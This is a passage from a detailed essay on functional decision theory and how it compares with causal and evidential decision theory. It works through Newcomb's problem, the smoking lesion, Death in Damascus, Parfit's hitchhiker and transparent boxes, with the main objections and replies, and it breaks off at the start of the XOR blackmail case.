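The word "banana" contains three tokens of a single type, the letter *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction, which comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, to explain how FDT differs from CDT. The agent's physical act is a token. The type is her decision function's giving that output for that input, and it may have other tokens in a copy of her or in a predictor's model. An agent who follows CDT intervenes on the token, so she supposes that her own act changes and the others stay as they are. An agent who follows FDT intervenes on the type, so she supposes that all of the tokens change together. In Newcomb's problem the graph becomes:

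Act ← Output of decision function → Prediction → Opaque box

The agent sets the output of her algorithm, and both her act and the contents of the box change with it. Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." She considers what would follow from each output her existing algorithm might give, rather than choosing which algorithm to have. All but one of these suppositions are logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything other than 7336.

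Yudkowsky distinguished an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987. A computation includes its input, so it always has the same result, whereas an algorithm can give different results for different inputs. Two people who reason in the same way but have different information are running the same algorithm on different inputs, so one person's choice need not determine the other's.

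### Which function does a machine compute?

The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical systems compute the same function. He imagined a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It might work out the sum and then return the negative of the answer. Or people in that country might use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it computes the same function as ours in a different notation. The physical process is the same either way. MacAskill concluded that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one interprets its symbols, and that FDT's advice therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

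He added that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process can run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of an algorithm. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm under one of these mappings. If she then supposed that her algorithm gave a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

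A reader commenting on MacAskill's essay replied that the two calculators don't need to compute the same function as long as one can translate each calculator's output into the other's. A simulation might print "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box", and she only needs to know that the two outputs correspond. This seems right, since someone who sees 7336 on the familiar calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one without deciding what the minus sign means.

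But the reply doesn't help with the economy, because a translation exists in that case and causes the problem. Abram Demski, who has worked on reasoning under logical uncertainty, agreed in another comment that this is one of the main obstacles, and that a successful account should not have this result. He argued that many people need such an account anyway, because anyone who thinks an organism's suffering depends on which computations it is running must also be able to say when a physical system is running one. If he is right, the problem is not unique to FDT, but that doesn't solve it, and someone who rejects that view of the mind can ignore his argument.

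*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 Alignment Forum post, proposes giving up the search for a definition. It replies to MacAskill and to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had recently raised the same difficulty. Under pragmatic FDT, an agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes whose inputs and outputs map onto those of her own decision process. For each one, she calculates how well she could do if her choice also determined what that process does, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She departs from CDT only if this gives her a higher expected utility. She can ignore the US economy, since nobody has suggested a usable match between it and a person's brain.

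She would use ordinary methods to look for matches. Identical code on two machines is an easy case, as are two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list. If she can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. Randomized trials can help show whether a predictor is tracking people's decisions or a gene correlated with them.

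This is a workable way to apply FDT, but it makes the right choice depend on which matches an agent can find. The post accepts that agents with different abilities will rightly choose differently. The method also assumes that when there is a match, the agent may reason as if her choice determined both sides of it. A follower of CDT can agree that a simulation matches her choice and still reject that assumption.

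### Noisy copies and near-copies

Random errors cause little trouble. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagined three calculators with slightly unreliable transistors, all computing 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat each display as evidence about the true result, as we would several unreliable effects of a single cause. Similarly, if a predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent but misreads the result 1% of the time, the agent's output still determines what the copy returns, and the prediction matches it 99% of the time.

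A near-copy is harder to handle, because a program that differs from the agent's by a few lines may compute a different function, even if the two agree on most inputs. Levinstein and Soares hold that when a predictor runs a decent approximation of the agent, supposing a different output for one should still mean supposing a different output for the other. But they concede that there is no full theory of when two functions are similar enough. Yudkowsky's 2009 list of gaps already included computations that are "uncertainly correlated" with others, and computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly.

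Such a theory can't just count how often two programs agree. A program that always returns "cooperate" will match any agent that cooperates, but it would have returned "cooperate" even if the agent had defected. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes a person who makes a similar mistake in a prisoner's dilemma against a machine. She knows that the machine has cooperated with agents who follow FDT, and she works out that an FDT agent would cooperate here, so she cooperates. This copies FDT's output but not the way that output depends on the other player. The machine foresees that she would reach the same conclusion whatever it did, so it defects.

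The same commenter argues that even a complete account of logical counterfactuals would yield only "Self-FDT", a theory whose followers can reliably cooperate only with agents that have exactly the same source code. Extending cooperation to other agents would require a test of whether two agents are similar enough, and the answer might depend on the decision. Another participant doubted that this matters much, expecting even a superintelligence to reason informally, as people do. Informal reasoning may be enough to recognize a twin, though the person who lost to the machine also relied on it.

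*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows for agents whose computations match only in part. Two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry and still both turn on the heating below a set temperature, and two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer but to nothing else. The post also cites research on programs that play games after reading each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 programs cooperated only if their code was identical, while Barasz and colleagues designed programs in 2014 that can cooperate even when their code differs. But these programs can inspect their opponents' code, which people facing a predictor usually can't do.

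### Predictors that rely on a trait

MacAskill's other main objection concerns predictors that do not model the agent's reasoning. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. It might instead know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the clear box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this. FDT would apparently treat these links as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

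Several readers replied that taking both boxes is the right answer when the predictor uses nationality. Suppose it fills the opaque box for every Scot and for no English person. One-boxers will be richer on average, because more of them are Scottish. But a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and an English person who takes both gets $1,000 instead of nothing. EDT would also recommend both boxes to an agent who knows her nationality and that the predictor used nothing else, since her choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. The example therefore doesn't count against FDT in particular. But applying FDT requires knowing how the predictor works, and the usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives only its accuracy.

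Other traits are harder to classify. An agent's past choices may have come from the same decision function she is using now, so a predictor that studies them may be learning about that function. Demski suggested that even nationality could be weakly connected to the agent's choice. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and that it is part of why they take both boxes. If an agent in that 10% supposes that she takes one box, perhaps she should suppose that the others do too, but this might not be enough to change the prediction.

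Levinstein and Soares run into the same difficulty with an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she does not want to die. They assume that whether she is a psychopath depends partly on what she would do in situations like this, and therefore on the output of her decision function. On this assumption, FDT recommends not pressing. But they acknowledge that one could instead treat psychopathy as a condition that influences her choice without depending on it. FDT makes no recommendation until someone has decided which of these graphs to use.

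MacAskill also objected that FDT's advice can change suddenly. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money is there because another agent examined the condition, saw that it would lead to one-boxing, and put the money in. FDT would presumably recommend taking one box, since there is now a predictor, but it seems arbitrary that this should matter. MacAskill then imagined a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

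A commenter who worked at MIRI replied that adding an observer makes no difference by itself, because in both versions the condition comes before the decision and does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. This is a good answer if the condition is something like a gene, but less helpful if the observer is scanning the agent's brain. A sufficiently detailed scan would capture how she makes decisions, and many possible scans fall between that and a test for one gene.

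The same commenter and Demski pointed out that sudden changes in advice are normal. If the price of one hotel rises a little at a time, at some point you should book the other one. Let *d* be how much taking one box instead of two would raise the chance of a full box under FDT. Taking one box then gains the agent *d* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better whenever *d* is more than 0.001. The reply works if *d* falls gradually from almost 1 for a perfect simulation to 0 for a predictor that uses nationality, because the advice then changes at the point where the two options are worth the same.

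But if two systems either compute the same function or don't, at some point a trivial physical difference will make *d* drop from nearly 1 to 0. Taking one box will then go from being almost $1 million better than taking both to being $1,000 worse. To avoid this, FDT needs dependence to come in degrees, which requires the theory of similarity that Levinstein and Soares say is missing. Pragmatic FDT softens the drop for an agent who is unsure whether there is a match, since she weights the match by its probability, but this won't help an agent who knows exactly how the predictor works.

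*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice will change abruptly, and more than once. A follower of pragmatic FDT takes both boxes if the predictor uses nationality and one box if it simulates her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real, and gets $1,001,000. Against a person with a good gut sense of what people will do, the post says she should usually take both boxes. It is hard to see why, since if one-boxing raised the chance of a full box by even one percentage point, it would gain her an expected $10,000 at a cost of $1,000.

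## The decision rule at work: Newcomb, the lesion, the twin and Death in Damascus

An agent who follows FDT calculates much as a follower of CDT does. She sets a node in a graph, works out what changes as a result, and compares expected utilities. But the node she sets is the output of her decision function, not her act. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the rule is:

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

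P is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what she has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what, both causally and subjunctively. One node in the graph represents FDT(P, G, x), the act that FDT selects given those inputs. The graph therefore contains a node for the result of a calculation that uses the graph, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a program can contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene showed, and that the agent can have a node for her decision before she knows its value.

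The rule needs a graph as input, and nobody has a general method for drawing it. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that doing the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem in FDT. For the standard puzzles, they draw the graph by hand from each puzzle's description. The choice of graph matters only in some problems, since CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it.

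### Newcomb's problem

The agent in Newcomb's problem observes nothing relevant, so *x* can be ignored. She first supposes that her decision function outputs "one box". Her act changes to match, and 99% of the time the prediction does too, so she puts the chance that the opaque box is full at 0.99. She then supposes that the function outputs "both boxes", which lowers that chance to 0.01. The predictor's accuracy and the $1,000 in the clear box do not depend on her decision function, so she holds them fixed.

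Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. Her figures match EDT's, but she gets them by intervening on a node rather than by treating her act as evidence.

This agent can foresee her own choice, so she is 99% sure that the box is full. An obvious objection is that she should then take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is confident only because she expects her decision function to return "one box". To consider taking both, she has to suppose that it returned something else, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She reasons this way without believing that any signal travels back in time.

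They answer the dominance argument in the same way. A follower of CDT compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed the link between prediction and choice, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral reason for preferring one of them. That seems right, but it only removes an argument for CDT. Someone who thinks an agent controls only her act can still reject the FDT comparison.

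### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, from 1980, is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

Gibbard and Harper saw that, for CDT and EDT, problems of this kind are Newcomb's problem under other names:

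| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| One-boxing predisposition | No lesion |
| Two-boxing predisposition | Lesion |
| Opaque box full | Agent survives |
| Take one box | Refrain |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |

If the agent's act reliably indicates whether she has the lesion, the expected value under EDT is again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. Under CDT, smoking is again worth $1,000 more, so she smokes. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

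An agent who follows FDT does both, because her graph is different in the two problems:

Newcomb: Act ← Output of decision function → Prediction → Opaque box

Lesion: Output of decision function → Act ← Lesion → Cancer

Supposing a different output changes the contents of the box, because the predictor fills it according to what it expects the agent to decide. It doesn't change her chance of cancer, which doesn't depend on any prediction of her decision.

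The details are awkward, because it isn't obvious how a lesion could influence an agent whose decision function has a fixed output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it changes her preferences. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1, but she can't tell which preferences she has. Each set of preferences gives her a different decision function, and the lesion determines which one controls her body. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion and *q* the probability that she would smoke without it. If she does in fact have the lesion, she calculates:

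Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability that this decision function is in control and $1,000 is the value of smoking.

Followers of EDT can also justify smoking. Under Eells's tickle defence, the agent notices her craving before she chooses, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose the craving makes her 90% sure that she has the lesion. Her chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 whatever she does, so refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000. Jeffrey's ratification test also supports smoking, since the decision to smoke passes and the decision to refrain fails. If she has decided to refrain, she probably has no lesion, but she would still gain $1,000 by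 smoking.

But both methods also lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret them as ways of revising the agent's expectations until she gives one-boxing a probability of zero, at which point EDT can no longer evaluate it. They claim FDT has the advantage of recommending both one-boxing and smoking without such additions.

They also conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to have agents who don't know their own desires, and they think the problem is unfair to EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. The correlation can hold only if the agent lives among people who choose differently from her and doesn't know it. These criticisms undercut the claim in their abstract that FDT achieves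 more utility than EDT in this problem.

### The cosmic ray problem

One of their replacements is simpler. An agent may take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she follows EDT and expects to take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, so it would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected. An agent who follows CDT or FDT takes the $100, since neither her act nor the output of her decision function affects whether a ray strikes.

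The trap depends on what the agent expects at the start. If she expects to take the $100, taking the $1 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, so EDT recommends the $100. A follower of EDT can reasonably ask why a sensible person would begin by expecting to make the worse choice. Still, the example shows that an agent using EDT has no way to correct such an expectation once she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares also use a blackmail problem in which the agent first receives a letter, and neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps EDT in that case.

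### The twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. They cannot communicate, and they know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

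A follower of CDT defects, as the identical programs did in Soares and Fallenstein's example, because defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that she and her twin are carrying out the same course of reasoning, and asks how it should end. She cooperates because both will cooperate if it ends in cooperation, and both will defect if it ends in defection.

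EDT and FDT agree in the twin case, but only FDT requires the agent to ask why the two choices match. If a lesion made people more likely to cooperate, an FDT agent would not treat her own cooperation as a way to get anyone else to cooperate.

### Death in Damascus

CDT at least gives a steady answer in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper showed in 1978 that it doesn't always do so. They used an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be and writes the place in an appointment book. If she is somewhere else on the day, she survives. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

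| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let *s* be the probability that the agent gives to her staying. Because Death predicts perfectly, *s* is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT she holds this probability fixed when comparing her options:

Stay: (1 − s) × $1,000,000

Flee: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

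If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she decides to flee. But once she is 90% sure that she will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she has a reason to switch back to staying.

The leading answer on behalf of CDT comes from Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, where he argues that critics misapply the theory by making agents commit themselves too early. The agent's first calculation tells her something about what she is likely to do, and so about where Death will be. She should take that into account and calculate again. As Levinstein and Soares explain the process, she becomes somewhat more confident of whichever option looks better, re-evaluates both, and repeats this until neither looks better than the other:

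(1 − s) × $1,000,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

s = $1,001,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.5005

She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay, and under CDT each option is then worth $499,500. Joyce holds that she may now do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at this point. Levinstein and Soares assume that she picks at random, with probabilities that match her beliefs. On that assumption she flees almost half the time, which costs her $1,000 each time, and she dies wherever she goes.

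Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's version often relies on miscalculated expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

FDT gives a stable recommendation to stay in Damascus. If the agent's decision function returns "stay", Death will be in Damascus and she gets nothing. If it returns "flee", Death will be in Aleppo and she loses $1,000. EDT also recommends staying. Joyce accepts that an agent who follows CDT may know that she will regret her choice, but he replies that rationality requires only that she maximize causal expected utility in light of all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

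In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous critic suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are contradictory and so could never arise. Levinstein and Soares say that little changes if Death is only a nearly perfect predictor. If he is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent values staying at $10,000 and fleeing at $9,000, so she still stays.

Joyce was responding to Andy Egan, whose psychopath button case is unstable in a similar way. In Wedgwood's version, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, pressing the button is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pressing is worth 0. Under CDT, an agent should press if she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that she is a psychopath. But she is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press. Joyce's procedure leaves her about 10% confident that she will press, and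 Levinstein and Soares grant that this is close to the right answer.

Wedgwood thinks she clearly should not press. Neither option passes the ratification test, so that test doesn't help either. But he still favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He proposes a theory that uses EDT's conditional probabilities but counts only how each option compares with the others in the same state of the world. So a person can accept that CDT fails in unstable cases without becoming a one-boxer.

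One of these cases is difficult for FDT too. In the murder lesion problem, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits him and −30 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and certain to miss. Levinstein and Soares suppose that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion. An agent following CDT stops deliberating when she thinks there is a 25% chance that she has the lesion, so she shoots about a quarter of the time and averages −7.5.

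FDT gives no answer until someone specifies how the lesion affects her. In Levinstein and Soares's version, people sometimes shoot or hold back automatically and otherwise do what FDT recommends. When FDT is in control, the chance of a lesion is still one in five, so shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares admit that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Defenders of CDT similarly attribute the poverty of two-boxers to something the agent could not have changed, though the two sides disagree about what she can change.

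### A coin and a mountain

Arif Ahmed's 2014 variant of Death in Damascus lets the agent pay for a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. In Levinstein and Soares's version, life is worth $1,000, travel is free and the coin costs $1. She is certain to die if she doesn't buy the coin, but has a 50% chance of surviving if she buys it and uses it to choose where to go.

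Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. Schwarz notes in *Dicing with death* that someone who is completely undecided is 50% confident that she would survive by staying and 50% confident that she would survive by going. More generally, staying is worth (1 − *s*) × $1,000 and going is worth *s* × $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Under FDT and EDT, staying and going are each worth nothing, so she buys the coin.

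Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows what is wrong with CDT. The agent believes that without the coin she will die wherever she goes, but when she chooses, she ignores that belief and relies on suppositions in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake. The LessWrong post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* describes Joyce's theory as a partial version of FDT. This description is helpful because an agent who follows his theory uses her link with the predictor to form her beliefs but ignores that link when comparing acts.

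In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends refusing the coin. He argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict everything except the toss, and that trying to explain this makes buying the coin look less obviously right. But this is easy to explain if the agent is a deterministic program. The predictor has read her source code and can't use it to predict a random device outside her.

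Levinstein and Soares devised Death on Olympus to rule out defending CDT with a version of the theory that buys the coin. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, or $500 after paying for the climb.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
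|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than going to either city, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An agent who follows FDT or EDT climbs and gets $500.

One-boxing is causally dominated too, so someone who accepts the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem may accept it here. But an important part of the usual defence of two-boxing is that the agent took all the money available. An agent who meets Death in Aleppo can't say anything similar, because she would have received $1,000 in Damascus.

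### A bet against followers of CDT

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet in which followers of CDT lose money to someone who can predict their choices. That person therefore has a reason to offer the bet, so how CDT handles such cases may matter even to people who never expect to meet Death or a Newcomb predictor.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he takes has a 25% chance of containing money, so the expected value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under EDT and FDT, he should buy neither box.

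If he follows CDT, he treats the probability that a box contains money as independent of his choice. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the probability that it contains money is p₀ + p₂. For the second box, it is p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 50% or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

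Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

The seller need not be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes and still profit on average. The buyer could try to be unpredictable, but a program whose source code the seller has read needs an outside source of randomness to do so. Even with a coin, the buyer never has a positive reason under CDT to toss it, and he has a reason not to if the seller can see him tossing it and empties the boxes when he does.

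The causal theory could also let the buyer use several sets of probabilities for the boxes that he considers reasonable, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would then decline both boxes here but still take both in Newcomb's problem. They call the bet a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but a two-boxer can avoid it with this change, without adopting EDT or FDT.

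Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends CDT without changing how it assigns probabilities. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must still be best at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails that test, and so does buying nothing, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. If she can foresee it, Schwarz says, then either buying nothing is the better choice or rationality gives no guidance.

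He finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the order A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the remaining one. If she plans to keep her box, the next one probably contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40 after the fee. If she plans to swap, her box probably contains −$100 and the next one $0, so swapping still leaves her $40 better off than keeping it. Under CDT she should therefore swap, whichever she plans to do, and she usually loses $60. An agent who follows EDT keeps her box and breaks even.

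Schwarz accepts that CDT recommends swapping. He replies that the set-up favours followers of EDT, as it does in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has put −$100 in the box that a follower of CDT takes first and $0 in the one that a follower of EDT takes. Others reject comparisons of winnings altogether. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a multi-stage choice in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT, and says that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories.

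Schwarz is less satisfied with the advice to stay undecided. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the agent at once if the agent ends up undecided. The agent ought to pick a city, but whichever one she picks, the other will then look better. Schwarz wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and he grants that these instructions should not "fall silent" in such cases.

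## Choosing after seeing the evidence: the hitchhiker, transparent boxes and blackmail

What an agent sees before she chooses may itself depend on a forecast of her choice. A traveller finds herself safe in a city because a driver expected her to pay him. A blackmailer writes to someone because he expects her to give in. CDT and EDT tell the agent to condition on what she has seen and compare the outcomes that are still possible. FDT handles observations differently, and this is a second way in which it departs from CDT, besides having her set the output of her decision function instead of her act. With *x* for what she has observed, the full rule for CDT is:

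CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Here she conditions on her observation, which rules out every possibility in which she saw something else. The FDT rule maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where *x* appears only in the name of the node she sets. Her graph has one node for her output on seeing *x* and another for her output on seeing *y*. If she sees *y*, she sets the second node instead of the first but uses the same probabilities.

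It may help to picture a sheet of instructions with a line for everything she might see. Her observation tells her which line to fill in. She judges each possible entry by how things would tend to go for an agent with that entry on her sheet, including in cases where she never reaches that line. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that fills in the whole sheet at once, but as far as they can tell this matters only in some problems with several agents.)

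Usually this makes no difference. If an agent sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, her entry for "rain" affects only what happens when it rains, so the other possibilities cancel out of the comparison. Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. The theories' recommendations differ when someone forecasts the agent's entry for an observation and acts on that forecast before she makes the observation.

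### Parfit's hitchhiker

This problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver offers to take the traveller to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If he takes her to the city, should she pay?

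Under CDT she shouldn't pay, because she is already safe and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. She shouldn't pay under EDT either, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. But an agent who knows she will reason like this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

An agent who follows FDT sets her output for the observation "I am in the city". The driver's judgement depends on that output, since he is judging whether she will pay. If he is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, her expected losses are:

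Output "pay": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Output "refuse": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So she pays. Both calculations include a chance of dying in the desert, although she can see that she is in the city. The driver only has to be slightly better than chance at detecting lies. If the driver's accuracy is *q*, the expected cost is $1,000,000 − $999,000 × *q* for paying and $1,000,000 × *q* for refusing, so paying is better whenever *q* is above about 0.50025.

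This analysis assumes that the agent can foresee her own decision. A lie detector responds to what she believes when she makes the promise. If she sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay, the driver would find her honest, and she could then change her mind in the city and keep the money.

### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone if she saw both boxes full. What she would do if she saw the second box empty doesn't affect whether the predictor fills it. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent sees $1,000 in the first box and $1,000,000 in the second.

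CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the second box is certainly full and the two together hold $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is also the most common view of what is rational. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output she might give on seeing a full box. Suppose she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, and get $1,000.

Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

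Output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. When she supposes that she takes both, she supposes that she would probably have been looking at an empty box. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint part of the second sum as "$110,00", where it should be $10,010. They also print a formula for this problem that mentions the full box as though it were a condition, but they rightly leave it out of the calculation, since conditioning on it would make taking both boxes $1,000 better.)

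This is the hitchhiker problem with different scenery:

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver takes her to the city | The predictor fills the box |
| The driver leaves her in the desert | The predictor leaves the box empty |
| Pay the driver $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 behind |
| Keep the $1,000 | Take both boxes |

Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker problem gives the payoffs here. An expected loss of $10,990 becomes a gain of $990,010, and a loss of $990,000 becomes a gain of $11,000.

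Some philosophers nevertheless think that the traveller should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid details of the stories mislead them, namely death in the desert in the first and the money left in the box in the second. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions much if they change with the framing.

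A follower of CDT could reply that the betrayal is a real difference between the cases. If the traveller values keeping her promise at more than $1,000, paying is also the right choice under CDT. But the dollar figures leave out that value, so the two problems no longer have the same payoffs. The comparison is a good argument only against someone who thinks even a completely selfish traveller should pay.

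### A letter about termites

The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes cause trouble for CDT and EDT alike. Soares and Fallenstein devised a different case to exploit followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call their version XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. It also predicts, without error, whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends her the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

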